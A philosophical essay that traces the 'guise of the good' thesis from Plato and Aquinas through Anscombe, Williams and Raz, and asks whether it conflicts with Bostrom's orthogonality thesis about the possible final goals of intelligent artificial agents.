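# The guise of the good and the final goals of artificial agents

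## What the thesis says and why it bears on an AI's goals

The guise of the good is a thesis in the philosophy of action, which studies what it is to want something or to do something on purpose. The thesis is that whatever an agent wants or intentionally does seems to that agent to be good in some respect. An intentional action is one that an agent does knowingly and, in the standard case, for a reason. Socrates, Aristotle and Aquinas all held some version of the thesis, and it is commonly regarded as the dominant view in the history of Western philosophy, as Louden notes in *Kant and the "Old formula of the schools"* (2021).

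The thesis also bears on a much newer question, whether a highly intelligent artificial agent could have making paperclips as its only final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that it could. Someone who accepts that every agent pursues its ends as good may doubt this, because it is hard to say what good such a machine would see in paperclips. Whether this is a good reason for doubt depends on exactly what the thesis claims, and philosophers have used much the same words for rather different claims over some twenty-four centuries.

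### The scholastic formula

Medieval philosophers stated the thesis in Latin as *quidquid appetitur, appetitur sub specie boni*, or "whatever is desired is desired under the guise of the good". *Specie*, translated here as "guise", can also mean aspect, appearance or form, according to Orsi's survey article *The Guise of the Good*.

The classic argument for the thesis comes from the thirteenth century. In *The Summa Theologica* (English edition of 1947), Aquinas argues that the will is directed only toward the good (part I-II, question 8, article 1). The will, he says, is a rational appetite, and an appetite is an inclination toward something. A thing inclines only toward what is like it and suits it. Everything that exists is, just by existing, a good of some kind. So every inclination, including the will's, is toward something good.

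Most modern defenders do without the step from existing to being good, which belongs to Aquinas's metaphysics and extends the argument to the tendencies of things without minds. The qualification he adds next has lasted. A natural tendency follows from the form a thing really has, and so aims at a real good, whereas the appetite of an animal or a person follows from a form the creature *apprehends*, or how things strike it. For the will to tend toward something, the agent need only apprehend it as good, even if it is not good "in very truth". A man who drinks foul water believing it wholesome still satisfies the formula, because he pursues an apparent good, which is something that seems good to the agent, whether or not it is.

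Aquinas considers an objection that critics still raise in other forms. The objection is that sight takes in both white and black, so a single power can extend to opposites, and the will should likewise extend to the bad as well as the good. He replies that the will does relate to both, by desiring the good and shunning the bad. This is a weak defence, because someone who believes that people sometimes pursue the bad will ask why the will can only shun it. He is more persuasive on ordinary alternatives such as speaking and staying silent. A person can will either one because there can be some good in each, so the thesis still allows considerable choice.

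The same question of the *Summa*, under the heading *The Objects of the Will*, also distinguishes ends from means, and talk of "final goals" depends on this distinction. An end is good and willed for its own sake, while a means is willed only because it leads to the end, so what a person wills in the means is the end. Aquinas's example is someone who first wants to be healthy and then, after thinking about how to get well, decides to send for a doctor. Health is the end, and sending for the doctor is the means. A final goal is an end in this sense, something an agent pursues for its own sake.

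### From Plato to Hume and Kant

The idea is much older than the Latin formula. In Plato's *Meno* (in a 1924 translation), Meno maintains that some people desire bad things while knowing that they are bad, and Socrates persuades him otherwise. Socrates argues that people who mistake a bad thing for a good one really desire the good. People who know that a thing is bad, and that it harms whoever gets it, must expect it to harm them. People are miserable to the extent that they are harmed, and nobody wishes to be miserable, so nobody desires what is bad. This argument is narrower than the later formula because it depends on the agent's own misery. It doesn't apply to someone who knowingly accepts misery for the sake of something else.

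In Plato's *Protagoras* (also in the 1924 translation), Socrates makes a stronger claim. He holds that no one willingly pursues what he thinks bad, and that no one who knows of a better course and is free to take it will take a worse one. His listeners agree only after granting that the pleasant is good and the painful bad.

Aquinas relies on Aristotle's phrase that the end is "a good, or an apparent good". How broadly Aristotle meant this is a matter of interpretation. Tenenbaum's handbook entry, also called *The Guise of the Good*, cites Jessica Moss's reading, on which Aristotle thought that all motivation involves the desired object appearing good.

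By the eighteenth century the thesis was familiar enough for Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason*, to call it "an old formula of the schools". In his version, we desire nothing except under the aspect of the good and avoid nothing except under the aspect of the bad. He thinks philosophers often use the formula correctly but also often use it in a harmful way, because its Latin is ambiguous.

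One ambiguity is in the Latin word *bonum*, which covers the meanings of two German words. *Das Gute* is the good, which reason judges, and *das Wohl* is a person's well-being, which is a matter of pleasure and pain. A patient facing surgery feels the operation as bad but recognises, by reason, that it is good. Kant finds the formula "at least very doubtful" if it means that we desire things only with a view to our well-being, but "indubitably certain" if it means that under the direction of reason we desire only what we hold to be good.

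Scholars disagree about how much this limits the thesis. Louden reads the words about reason's direction as a real restriction and concludes that, for Kant, people do not always act under the guise of the good. In *Between 'Indubitably Certain' and 'Quite Detrimental' to Philosophy*, Carvalho (2023) argues that the thesis also covers immoral action, because even a wicked agent acts on principles and takes them to support the choice.

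The other ambiguity, which Kant describes in a footnote, matters more for what follows. "Under the aspect of the good" may mean either that we desire something because we represent it as good or that we represent it as good because we desire it.

Thomas Hobbes had already taken the second option. In the chapter of *Leviathan* called *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*, he writes that whatever a man desires is what "he for his part calleth good", and that nothing is good "simply and absolutely". Hobbes could still repeat the old formula, and a few chapters later he more or less does, writing that the object of a man's every voluntary act is some good to himself. But goodness no longer explains desire. According to Orsi's editorial *The modern guise of the good*, which here follows the historian Thomas Pink, calling a thing good only marks the fact that getting it would satisfy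 the desire. Spinoza is blunter, saying that we judge a thing good because we want it, and not the other way round.

David Hume often appears with Hobbes as an opponent of the thesis because, in a remark Tenenbaum quotes, he calls a passion "an original existence" without any "representative quality". On this view, a desire could not present its object as good or as anything else. But the reversal fits only part of Hume's view. In the *Treatise of Human Nature*, he uses "good" and "evil" to mean pleasure and pain, and he says that most of the direct passions arise from them. The exceptions are a few instincts, including hunger, lust and the wish to see our enemies punished, which "produce good and evil, and proceed not from them, like the other affections". On this account, someone who wants revenge will enjoy getting it, but the desire does not arise from the prospect of enjoyment.

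If Hobbes is right, the formula holds of anything that has desires, whatever it desires, so it could not count against any goal. A version that might rule out the paperclip-maker has to say that an agent wants things because they seem good to it. Most modern defenders favor this kind of version. According to Orsi, the thesis fell into relative obscurity after Kant until Elizabeth Anscombe revived it in *Intention* (1957).

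### Claims that are easy to run together

Some philosophers hold the thesis about desire and others hold it about intentional action. According to Orsi's survey, Joseph Raz states it for intentions and the actions that carry them out, Jennifer Hawkins defends it for desires alone, and Tenenbaum accepts both. If nobody can act intentionally without a corresponding desire, the claim about desire implies the claim about action, but the claim about action does not imply the claim about desire. A person might feel a passing urge to throw a ringing phone into a canal, see no good in doing so, and keep the phone. Such an urge, if it is possible, is a counterexample to the claim about desire but not to the claim about action, since the person never acts on it.

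Seeing some good in an action also doesn't require judging it the best thing to do. A smoker may light a cigarette while thinking she would do better to abstain. This is an example of akrasia, which means intentionally doing what one judges to be worse than an available alternative. Socrates in the *Protagoras* has to deny that akrasia happens. The usual modern thesis can allow it, provided the cigarette still appeals to the smoker in some way, perhaps as a relief.

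"Good" in this thesis covers more than "morally good". Orsi's survey treats it as a stand-in for many more specific words, such as beneficial, agreeable, beautiful, morally right, or the lesser evil. Carvalho, explaining Kant, gives the example of a murderer who picks a certain poison because it leaves no trace. The choice is good as a means to the murderer's end, and other people can follow the reasoning even if they reject the end. So the thesis does not rule out agents doing terrible things, and its defenders never supposed that it did.

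The converse thesis is that an agent desires whatever it sees as good. Some defenders of the guise of the good accept this too, because they think that desiring a thing and its seeming good are the same state. But the converse is a separate claim, and on the face of it a less plausible one, since many people think it would be good to know Finnish but have no desire to learn it. I suspect that much of the hope that a clever machine would come to want what is valuable rests on the converse.

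The thesis implies only that if a machine wants paperclips, they seem good to it in some respect. To conclude that a machine that saw the value of human lives would want to protect them, we also need the converse, that an agent wants whatever seems good to it. The new desire must also be strong enough to outweigh the machine's existing desires.

An everyday example from Orsi's survey shows how little the thesis implies about people's pleasures or characters. Orsi stops writing, walks to the medicine cabinet, puts in some eye drops and goes back to work. To explain this as he would himself, we have to mention that his eyes felt tired and that the drops seemed to him a good idea. The explanation still holds if he picked up an irritating saline solution by mistake, and it needs only a small change if his sole purpose was to make his doctor happy. That last possibility separates the thesis from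 psychological hedonism, the view that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure, because he can see a point in pleasing the doctor even if the drops sting and he expects no enjoyment from any of it. The thesis also doesn't imply that people are morally good. If he used the drops to fake tears and get money out of a relative, he would still see something good in what he was doing, namely the money, so the thesis would still apply to him.

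According to Orsi's survey, defenders mean the thesis to describe what desire or intentional action is, much as a chemist who gives the composition of water describes what water is. If the thesis were only a generalisation about human beings, it would have no bearing on machines, since a regularity in human psychology need not hold for a mind that engineers built differently.

### The orthogonality thesis

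The opposing claim is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. It holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ...", so an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle have "more or less any final goal". Besides the paperclip-maker, his examples include an AI whose sole fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and another that calculates the decimal places of pi for ever.

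The "more or less" covers a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also limits the thesis to what is possible, so it does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a powerful system whatever goal they chose.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which does not include sensitivity to which ends are worth having. He illustrates the point with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thinks this indifference is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, because the man might still be a superb planner, which would make him intelligent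 in the sense that the orthogonality thesis requires. Bostrom's arguments for the thesis draw on Hume's view that belief alone cannot motivate, though he does not think they depend on it.

The two theses look opposed. According to the guise of the good, an agent's final goal must seem good to it. But according to orthogonality, a highly intelligent agent can have a final goal in which it is hard to find anything good, such as a world full of paperclips.

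## Anscombe's argument from the question "Why?"

The best-known modern argument for the guise of the good starts from an ordinary exchange in which one person asks another why she is doing something and she explains. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe argues that intentional actions differ from everything else people do because a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to them. In that sense, a positive answer gives the agent's reason for acting.

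Explaining intentional action in terms of reasons for acting could easily become circular, because the obvious way to explain "a reason for acting" is to say that it is what an intentional action has. To avoid this, Anscombe sorts the answers people give to the question "Why?". People sometimes answer by denying that the question applies. Suppose a man leans against a wall and presses a doorbell, and the neighbour asks why he is ringing it. If he truthfully says he didn't know he was ringing it, then he was not ringing it intentionally, though he may have been leaning on the wall intentionally. So an action can be intentional under one description and not under another.

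Other answers give a cause where the questioner wanted a reason. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" explains what happened, but being startled was not the speaker's reason for doing anything. Anscombe calls such a cause a mental cause. She admits that the line between causes and reasons is not always sharp, and "I put it down because he told me to" could fall on either side.

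For Anscombe, an action is intentional because of its place in an order of reasons, which we can bring out by repeating the question "Why?" She denies that intentional actions contain an extra ingredient, such as an inner act of will, that other movements lack.

### One chain, answer by answer

Anscombe's main example is a man pumping water into a house. He knows that someone has poisoned the water. The people in the house are the leaders of a murderous regime.

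In Anscombe's example, a man is moving his arm up and down. If we ask "Why?", the answer is that he is working a pump. If we keep asking, we learn that he is pumping to top up the water in the house, and that he is topping it up to poison the people who drink it. Up to this point, each answer describes something he is already doing by moving his arm. Anscombe treats this as one action with four descriptions, where each of the first three is a means to the next.

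We can keep asking why. He wants to poison these people to bring down the regime, and he wants that because better people will then take over and everyone will be able to live well. If someone now asks what he wants everyone to live well *for*, it is hard to know what kind of answer would satisfy them.

The last few answers to "Why?" differ from the earlier ones. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, counts bringing down the regime as part of what the man is doing, but not bringing about a utopia, since he has no working idea of how the regime's fall would lead to one. On Millgram's reading, the hope of a good life for everyone gives the action its point but is not a further thing he is doing.

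When the man plans the poisoning, he goes through the chain in the opposite direction. Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* that the question "Why?" leads from means to end, while an agent working out what to do reasons from the end back to the means.

Different answers can change what the man does intentionally, even if his arm moves in the same way. Suppose he knows about the poison but says he didn't care and was only doing his job. Then the chain runs from moving his arm to pumping to doing his job, and poisoning is not part of it. Anscombe does not think a man can settle his intentions just by announcing them, but if this answer is true, he knowingly poisons the household without intending to.

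Every such chain must end somewhere. Aristotle seems to infer that all chains stop at the same end, and Anscombe rejects the inference. Every road may end at some town without all roads ending at the same one. So her argument does not require that everything people do aims at a single supreme good, such as happiness.

### Where the questions stop

Anscombe calls a description of what someone wants a "desirability characterisation" if, once it is given, the question "What do you want that for?" no longer arises. In Millgram's example, a man is standing in line at an amusement park to get a ticket, he wants the ticket so that he can ride the roller coaster, and he wants to ride it because it is fun. Fun is what makes the ride worth taking, not something else he will do afterwards. The questioner can still ask what is fun about it, and he might say that it is thrilling, but the questioner is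 then asking for more detail, not for a further purpose.

Anscombe allows many end points besides pleasure, such as that a thing is healthy or that it meets a need. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, discusses a farmer who is going to market to buy a Jersey cow because any farm like his could do with one. Someone might wonder why his farm could do with a Jersey, but it would be absurd to accept that it could and still ask what he wants one for.

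In Anscombe's most uncomfortable example, a Nazi facing death reasons that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. Anscombe accepts this as a desirability characterisation, so nobody can continue the same series of questions by asking why he wants to do what befits him. She thinks his reasoning is still open to criticism. Other people can call his conception of what befits him vile, even though they understand what he sees in the killing.

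Anscombe requires the answer to be intelligible, but it need not be moral or true. A man may be wrong that a tonic is healthy, but on her account the feature he names must still be of a kind that makes things good, as health is. She holds that the good takes many forms (*bonum est multiplex*), and she would even find Milton's Satan intelligible when he takes evil as his good, provided he can say what is good about its being evil.

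Anscombe also holds that no characterisation of a thing compels anyone to want it, so her argument does not support the converse thesis that an agent desires whatever it sees as good.

Gosling doubts that the stopping points are as special as they look. He imagines a man who loves good food and whose friends persuade him that only healthy food is enjoyable. The man orders a nut cutlet, and when the waiter asks why, he says that it is healthy. On Anscombe's view the questions should stop there, but the man can add that he wants healthy food because it is pleasant. Anscombe can meet this objection by weakening her claim slightly. Perhaps a desirability characterisation makes a further answer unnecessary for understanding the desire, but not impossible.

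Gosling's breakfast example is harder for Anscombe. A tourist searches a small town for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. When a friend asks what is good about breakfast, he says he supposes it keeps you going through the morning, but he had never thought of this before, and it played no part in his search. He reasoned carefully about how to get breakfast while treating it as just what one has in the morning. Gosling suspects that health and pleasure are like breakfast, and that people stop asking "Why?" when they reach them because everyone is used to people wanting them.

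Anscombe's best reply is probably that the tourist only has to be *able* to say what he sees in breakfast. Gosling anticipates this and asks what would stop us from counting any attractive feature of the thing, even one the agent knew nothing about, if the agent need not have had the characterisation in mind. One could answer that the tourist must recognise the feature as what appealed to him all along, but in Gosling's story he doesn't. The example seems to show that people can reason towards an end without seeing it under any particular form of the good, at least when the end is a habit.

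Gosling then extends the point to a whole society. Its members justify nearly everything they do as preserving life or increasing knowledge, and knowledge takes priority when the two conflict. They reason well about means, but they find neither goal attractive and do not understand what someone who asks what is attractive about them wants to know. Gosling grants that these people are chilling, but he dismisses calling them machines as mere abuse. He does not claim to have proved that such beings are possible, but he thinks that anyone who denies that intelligent beings could simply accept certain goals needs an argument, and Anscombe's remarks about when questions stop do not provide one.

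### Mud, green books and radios

Anscombe's support comes largely from cases where the chain of answers to "Why?" breaks. In one, a man says he wants a saucer of mud, and when asked what for, he says he just wants it. A patient listener will look for something about the mud that might appeal to him, such as that it is a symbol of something, that he finds it delightful, or that he likes having a thing of his own. Any of these would help make sense of his desire. But if he replies that, according to philosophers, anything can be an object of desire and he merely happens to want this, Anscombe calls his reply "fair nonsense", in a passage quoted in *Guise of the Good* (Tenenbaum 2013).

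We have no description of the mud, or of having it, that shows what the man sees in it. His wish is puzzling for that reason, not because mud is an odd thing to want. Anscombe also imagines a man who wants a pin, and as Millgram notes, that wish begins to make sense if the man struts about with the pin as though it were a tiny cane.

Tenenbaum raises a different worry about Anscombe's example. A saucer of mud is neither an action nor a state of affairs, so "he wants a saucer of mud" may sound wrong for the same reason that "he believes a saucer of mud" does. Tenenbaum points out that this worry does not apply if the man instead wants, say, to own a saucer of mud.

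Anscombe's example of the green books raises a different difficulty. A man hunts out every green book in his house and spreads them carefully on the roof. When someone asks why, he says "for no particular reason". This is a real action, and the trouble he has taken seems to call for a purpose, which he says he does not have. Anscombe does not object to the words themselves, but she says we cannot understand the man who uses them here.

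"For no particular reason" can be a perfectly good answer to the question "Why?". Someone who raps his knuckles on a gong as he walks past may have nothing more to say about it. He has answered the question rather than refused it, just as a person who says "none" answers a question about how much money is in his pocket. His act is intentional although it serves no further end. This matters for the guise of the good because it suggests that some intentional actions have no desirability characterisation at all. The exception may be narrow, however. Millgram notes that late in the book, when discussing "I just want to" as an explanation of what someone intends to do, Anscombe thinks it fair to ask what is pleasant or interesting about it.

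People can act for no particular reason, as in the gong example, only because they often act for reasons. Anscombe argues that if "for no particular reason" were the only answer anyone ever gave, there would be no such question as "Why?" in her sense, and so no intentional actions.

In 1993 the philosopher Warren Quinn added a third example, which Tenenbaum describes in his handbook entry, *The Guise of the Good*. A man turns on every radio he comes across, though he has no interest in music or in anything else that comes of having a radio on. Turning on one radio for no particular reason would be easy to understand, but he does it too regularly for it to be a whim. Unlike the man with the mud, he does more than talk. He has a settled disposition to get radios turned on, and some philosophers think that a desire is nothing more than such a disposition. But he sees nothing good about a radio's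 being on, so his disposition does not make turning on the next one seem reasonable, even to him.

Quinn concludes that a bare disposition cannot show an action in a reasonable light. Tenenbaum goes further and says that what the man does would arguably not count as intentional action at all. Tenenbaum is right to say "arguably", because the man knows what he is doing and can explain that he is reaching for the knob to turn the radio on. The only thing he cannot explain is why he turns the radio on. Whether that failure would rule out strange final goals is a separate question.

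Someone who rejects the guise of the good can insist that these desires are unusual but coherent. Tenenbaum accepts that the examples do not settle the matter, and Boyle and Lavin (2010), in *Goodness and Desire*, explain why no single example could. To describe a case as desiring something without regarding it as good, or as not really desiring it, we have to apply the concepts whose connection is in dispute. The examples of the mud, the books and the radios make the thesis attractive, but its defenders still need to explain what it is to act for a reason.

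### What Anscombe herself held

Philosophers disagree about whether Anscombe accepted the guise of the good as a general thesis. Boyle and Lavin place her in a tradition that runs from Aristotle through Aquinas and Kant. On their account, her question seems to lead to the good because, when we ask someone why she wants a thing, we expect her to say what speaks in favour of having it, not how the desire arose. Tenenbaum is more cautious in his handbook entry, saying only that she seems to have endorsed some version of the thesis. In a survey also called *The Guise of the Good*, Orsi writes that Anscombe's version seems to cover both wanting and intentional action, but he concedes in a note that her acceptance of the thesis is controversial.

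Gosling reads her more narrowly, as connecting the good with wanting something *for a reason* and leaving out both idle yearnings and things people do just because it occurs to them. Millgram warns that readers who are too quick to find in her work the old view that all action aims at the good tend to overlook how original her notion of a desirability characterisation is. Kieran Setiya, a leading critic of the thesis, agrees with her that intentional action requires an answer to "Why?" but denies that the agent must see the answer as a good reason.

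Gosling's reading fits the text best. Anscombe could hardly have held that everyone who acts intentionally sees some good in the action, since she allows that people sometimes act for no particular reason. But she does seem committed to the thesis within the narrower range. She compares wanting's relation to good with judging's relation to truth. A person who judges something takes it to be true, and a person who wants something, in the sense that leads to reasoned action, takes it to be good, though either may be mistaken.

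### Williams's "extra step"

Bernard Williams thought that even ordinary wanting does not involve this much. His argument takes up barely a page of *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), and other philosophers had largely overlooked it until Orsi reconstructed it in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*.

Williams was attacking an attempt to derive morality from rational agency. The attempt begins with the claim that anyone who wants certain outcomes must think them good. Agents need freedom to secure those outcomes, so they must think their own freedom good too, and it may take little more argument to get from there to valuing the freedom of others. Williams rejects the opening claim. He writes that it takes "an extra step" to go from saying that you want something to saying that it is good.

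Orsi finds three arguments for this. One concerns personal ends. To call a thing good, in an ordinary sense, is to suppose that other people could also recognise it as good, but a person can be devoted to a football team without supposing this. A defender might reply that the agent sees the thing as good *for her*. The argument from immediate ends addresses this reply. What is good for someone has to do with her longer-term interests, and she can suddenly want something without thinking about those.

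The third argument is about an agent who places all the value in her life in satisfying one desire. A woman might value only a spiritual and celibate life but still want sex. If every desire presents its object as good, then she also places some value on sex, so she doesn't value only one thing. Williams thinks she could value only one thing, because she could have several desires when only one matters to her.

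Defenders can reply that desiring something need not involve judging it good. Perhaps it only has to appear good, or perhaps desiring is itself a way of taking something as good. Orsi is not persuaded, because Williams's objection concerns the word "good", however the agent comes to apply it. If the woman's desire for sex is any kind of evaluation, it conflicts with her other evaluations, but the example was supposed to involve no such conflict. Orsi also considers special kinds of goodness, such as being good for me in a sense that would not carry over to someone exactly like me, but he thinks philosophers would be inventing these to save the theory. It also doesn't help to say that the good in a thing is that I find it good, since we can then ask what I find good in it.

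Orsi does not treat any of these arguments as a refutation. The arguments from personal and immediate ends rest on intuitions about cases, and we might give up those intuitions if the guise of the good explained enough about action. He finds the argument about the woman with one value more troublesome. One response would be to loosen the thesis so that an agent must see some of her ends as good, but not necessarily all.

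Williams's objection has less force against Anscombe than against a defender of the general thesis. Williams finds a perspective that other people can share in the word "good", but not in mere wanting. That perspective is already present when one person asks another "Why?" The football fan may not have taken it up when he simply wanted his team to win. But to make himself understood, he has to offer something the questioner can follow, such as the excitement of a close match or loyalty to the place where he grew up.

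If Anscombe's argument is sound, it seems to show only that an agent must be able to say what is desirable about what she is after in order to be understood as acting for a reason. It doesn't show that anyone who fails this condition is helpless or disorganised, since Quinn's man may be very good at finding radios and turning them on. It also doesn't show that people pursue ends because they see some good in them. To establish that, a defender has to show that acting for a reason consists, at least in part, in taking the reason to be a good one.

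## Raz's belief version and Setiya's objection

Joseph Raz tried to supply this missing step with an account of what intentions and reasons are. Raz (2008), in *On the Guise of the Good*, builds the thesis from three propositions, which he regards as conceptual truths:

1. When people act intentionally, they act for reasons, as they themselves see those reasons.
2. If we say which intention makes an action intentional, we also say a good deal about the agent's reason for it.
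3. A fact is a reason for an action because it shows that the action has some value.

Raz concludes that anyone who acts intentionally believes that there is some good in the action, and acts because of that belief. Having the belief isn't enough. A man running from a dog may believe that running is good for his heart, but he isn't running because of that belief.

This is the belief version of the thesis. Raz says little about the middle proposition. His argument depends on two links, one from intention to reasons and one from reasons to value.

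### Beliefs that are not in mind

People often act without thinking about the value of what they do, and Raz begins with two examples of people who would deny having any such thought. In the first, managers want to close a colliery, and the miners are voting on whether to accept the closure and the redundancy money. One miner who is voting against is asked whether he hopes to keep the mine open, and he says "No hope. Just principles". In the second, Johnny sits in the bath, announces that he is a fish and slaps the water with his palm. Asked why, he says that this is what fish do.

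Raz accepts that the thesis attributes to both of them a belief they might not acknowledge. To make this plausible, he distinguishes believing something from thinking it. He believes his mother was thirty when he was born, though he had gone some twenty years without thinking of it. A belief can also lead someone to act, and guide what he does, while he is thinking about something else.

Raz can accommodate the miner fairly easily. When the miner denies that his vote will do any good, he means that it won't have good results. Raz uses "value" more broadly, so that an action can have value because a sound principle requires it. The miner believes that a principle requires his vote, and Raz is only redescribing that belief. On this account an agent needs some belief about his action that other people could correctly describe as a belief that the action has a good-making feature. He doesn't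 need the concepts of value, reason or intention himself.

Johnny is a harder case. If he is a child, he may only partly grasp the concepts in question, and adults routinely credit children with beliefs that they are still learning to have. But if he is a grown man playing the fool, a long explanation might persuade him that there is some good in pretending to be a fish. That would give him a new belief, whereas Raz has to show that he already had it when he slapped the water.

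There may be no separate evidence that Johnny had this belief. Raz is willing to attribute it to him on the basis of the thesis itself, because Johnny acted intentionally and intentional action involves such a belief. Raz compares this with inferring that Johnny believes his brother is unmarried from his belief that his brother is a bachelor. He admits that this helps only once we have grounds for accepting the thesis. The comparison is also imperfect, because almost anyone who knows the word "bachelor" will agree at once that the brother is unmarried, whereas Johnny resists. Raz thinks Johnny resists because he hasn't fully mastered the concept of a reason or of the good, and that philosophers who reject the thesis make much the same mistake.

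Raz does have two further grounds in Johnny's case. There is an obvious belief to attribute to Johnny, that playing at being a fish is fun, and nothing else explains the splashing. Some of the cases Raz discusses later lack both grounds.

### Why an intention might include a belief about value

Raz's positive argument starts from Anscombe's observation that people who act intentionally know what they are doing. Knowledge alone doesn't make an action intentional, since a man who slips on ice may know that he is falling. According to Raz, intentional actions differ from other actions in that agents do them because of what they believe about them, and these beliefs guide the action until it is finished. This suggests that the agents approve of what they are doing, and what people approve of is value.

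Raz acknowledges that "approve" is too strong for akratic or half-hearted actions, so he claims only that agents see *some* good in what they do. He describes talk of "endorsing" an action as a metaphor for the feature he wants to explain.

Raz compares intentions to emotions. Fear involves the thought that one is in danger, as well as a feeling. Envy likewise involves the thought that someone else is better off in some desirable respect. Similarly, Raz thinks an intention is partly made up of a belief that the action has something attractive about it.

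A critic can accept much of this and still object that being guided by beliefs in acting doesn't imply approving of the action. To tie a knot, I need beliefs about which end goes over which, and these beliefs guide my fingers whether or not I think the knot is worth tying. Raz needs a further argument that a belief about value also guides me.

### Independent and embedded intentions

Before testing the thesis against examples, Raz separates two things that we call intentions. An *independent intention* is one that a person can have while not doing what she intends. Raz intends to fly to New York next week, for example, and even when he is asleep or gossiping with friends, he can still intend to finish his paper. An *embedded intention* is part of how someone acts. While absorbed in a flaw in his argument, Raz picks up a glass of water and sips from it. He drinks intentionally, in that he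 controls his movements to fit a belief about what he is doing, but he may have had no independent intention to drink.

Every intentional action has an embedded intention, so the claim that people who act intentionally act for reasons must hold for embedded intentions too. Raz's example of a bomber, Ignatius, is a counterexample to the claim as it stands. Ignatius puts a bomb on a commercial flight to destroy some incriminating documents, and he is certain that everyone on board will die. He would have been just as happy if the documents had been on an empty, pilotless plane. Raz thinks that Ignatius kills these people intentionally, even though Ignatius sees no reason to kill them and their deaths are not a means to his end.

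Raz therefore amends the claim. An action is intentional only if the agent believes that there is a reason for it, or for another action by which he knowingly does it. Ignatius believes that he has a reason to destroy the documents, and he knows that by destroying them he will kill the passengers. His intention to kill derives entirely from his intention to destroy the documents.

Ignatius is a problem for the original claim only if his killing counts as intentional. Anscombe's pumper, if he was only doing his job, knew about the poison but did not intend to poison anyone. If we treat Ignatius the same way, he kills knowingly but not intentionally, and the claim needs no amendment.

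Many ordinary activities have parts for which the agent sees no separate reason. A lecturer says "and then" intentionally, but probably has no belief about why those two words are worth saying. Her independent intention to give the lecture governs the words. Raz considers whether something similar holds for everything people do intentionally, so that an independent intention governs each intentional action and every independent intention involves a belief in a reason. Every intentional action would then be connected to a belief in a reason, though sometimes only indirectly.

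Idle movements, such as running a hand through one's hair while talking or scratching at the surface of a table, count against this proposal. Raz argues that people usually have no independent intention to do these things, either beforehand or at the time. He puts little weight on their saying that they did it for no reason, because they might mean that the reason was too slight to mention. He concludes that independent intentions do not govern all intentional actions, and he weakens the thesis to the claim that *when people act with an independent intention*, they act for reasons, as they see them.

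The weaker thesis no longer has to cover Anscombe's man who idly raps on a gong as he passes. But Raz notices that weakening the thesis may undermine his argument for it, which was that it explains what intentional action is. If people can act intentionally without believing that they have a reason, such a belief can't be what makes every intentional action intentional.

### Degrees of intentionality

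The weakened thesis has exceptions too. Jane, acting on a suggestion planted under hypnosis, goes to her wardrobe, puts on a dress, takes it off and puts it back. Rachel, a kleptomaniac, walks out of a supermarket with a tin of pickled gherkins she hasn't paid for. Both know what they are doing and control their movements so as to succeed, and both deny that they saw any reason to do it. Raz believes them. Unlike in Johnny's case, there is no obvious belief to attribute to either of them, and hypnosis or kleptomania already explains what they did.

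He doesn't think they refute the thesis, because he thinks actions can be more or less intentional. We use several criteria to call an action intentional, and it can meet some fully and others only in part. Jane and Rachel meet the criteria of knowledge and control. But a hypnotist or a disorder has imposed these goals on them, so the actions are not completely their own.

This gives Raz a test for exceptions. An exception doesn't count against his view if whatever explains the missing belief in value also explains why the action is less than fully intentional. When someone kicks a chair in anger, loosened control explains both. When someone makes idle movements, lack of attention explains both. For example, a man stroking his hair may not notice if he starts flattening it instead, and he wouldn't mind if he did notice.

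Raz adds that idle actions seldom reach beyond a person's own body. He claims that nobody can kick a ball or turn on a tap without attending to it, and that nobody can attend to it without believing that there is some point in doing so. This seems too strong, since people often turn on taps absent-mindedly. In a footnote, Raz himself mentions finding himself at a cash machine without having noticed what he was doing. He says that he didn't intentionally withdraw money, though his movements may have been intentional.

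Jamie's case is more difficult. An accident outside his window has just left people horribly injured. He can't help them, and he knows the sight will disgust him, but he feels drawn to the window, looks out, and is physically ill. He hasn't been hypnotised, he could have stayed away, and he is paying close attention. Yet he says he had no reason to look.

Raz gives two accounts of Jamie that don't fit together well, since Jamie believes there is some good in looking only on the second. Raz first treats Jamie as an exception who is confused. Jamie may not realise that satisfying an urge can be a reason, and a truth about a concept can't fail just because somebody misuses the concept. Later Raz says Jamie does see some good in looking, because it will relieve the tension of wondering and probably give him some pleasure, but disapproves of himself so strongly that he won't admit it.

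The later account is psychologically plausible for many people in situations like Jamie's. But Raz's evidence for it is that Jamie decided to look when he could have resisted, and unless the thesis is true, this doesn't show that he saw some good in looking. Raz himself says that we may infer a belief in value from a belief in a reason so long as there is no evidence that the agent lacks the belief in value, and a sincere denial is such evidence. Such denials are less of a problem for the attitude version, on which the object of a desire can appear good to someone who doesn't believe that it is.

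The hypnosis and the idle movements don't by themselves undermine the thesis's claim to explain intentional action. Raz can identify these exceptions by an imposed goal or a wandering mind, without mentioning value, so he isn't simply defining "fully intentional" to suit himself. But Jane and the man stroking his hair do act intentionally to some extent, and a belief in value can't explain that. Their control over what they are doing, guided by their beliefs about it, presumably explains it. If such control explains some intentional actions without any belief in value, Raz has to show why it doesn't explain the rest.

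### Setiya's objection

Kieran Setiya thinks it does explain the rest, or very nearly. His wider target is ethical rationalism, which Silverstein (2010) describes in *The Standards of Practical Reasoning* as the idea that we can understand good practical thought apart from ethical virtue. Rationalists hope to derive the standards of good reasoning about what to do from the nature of intentional action. If to act at all is to aim at the good, they have a promising start. Setiya rejects the guise of the good in *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007) partly to deny them this support.

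One of Setiya's arguments in that book concerns the knowledge from which Raz also begins. In an interview with 3:AM, Setiya agrees with Anscombe that people ordinarily know spontaneously what they are doing intentionally, and gives the example "I am typing at the computer." According to Kirwin's *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, Setiya argues that seeing good in an action does nothing to explain this knowledge, because a person can know that it would be good to type without typing. Kirwin doubts that defenders of the thesis ever meant it to explain how people know what they are doing.
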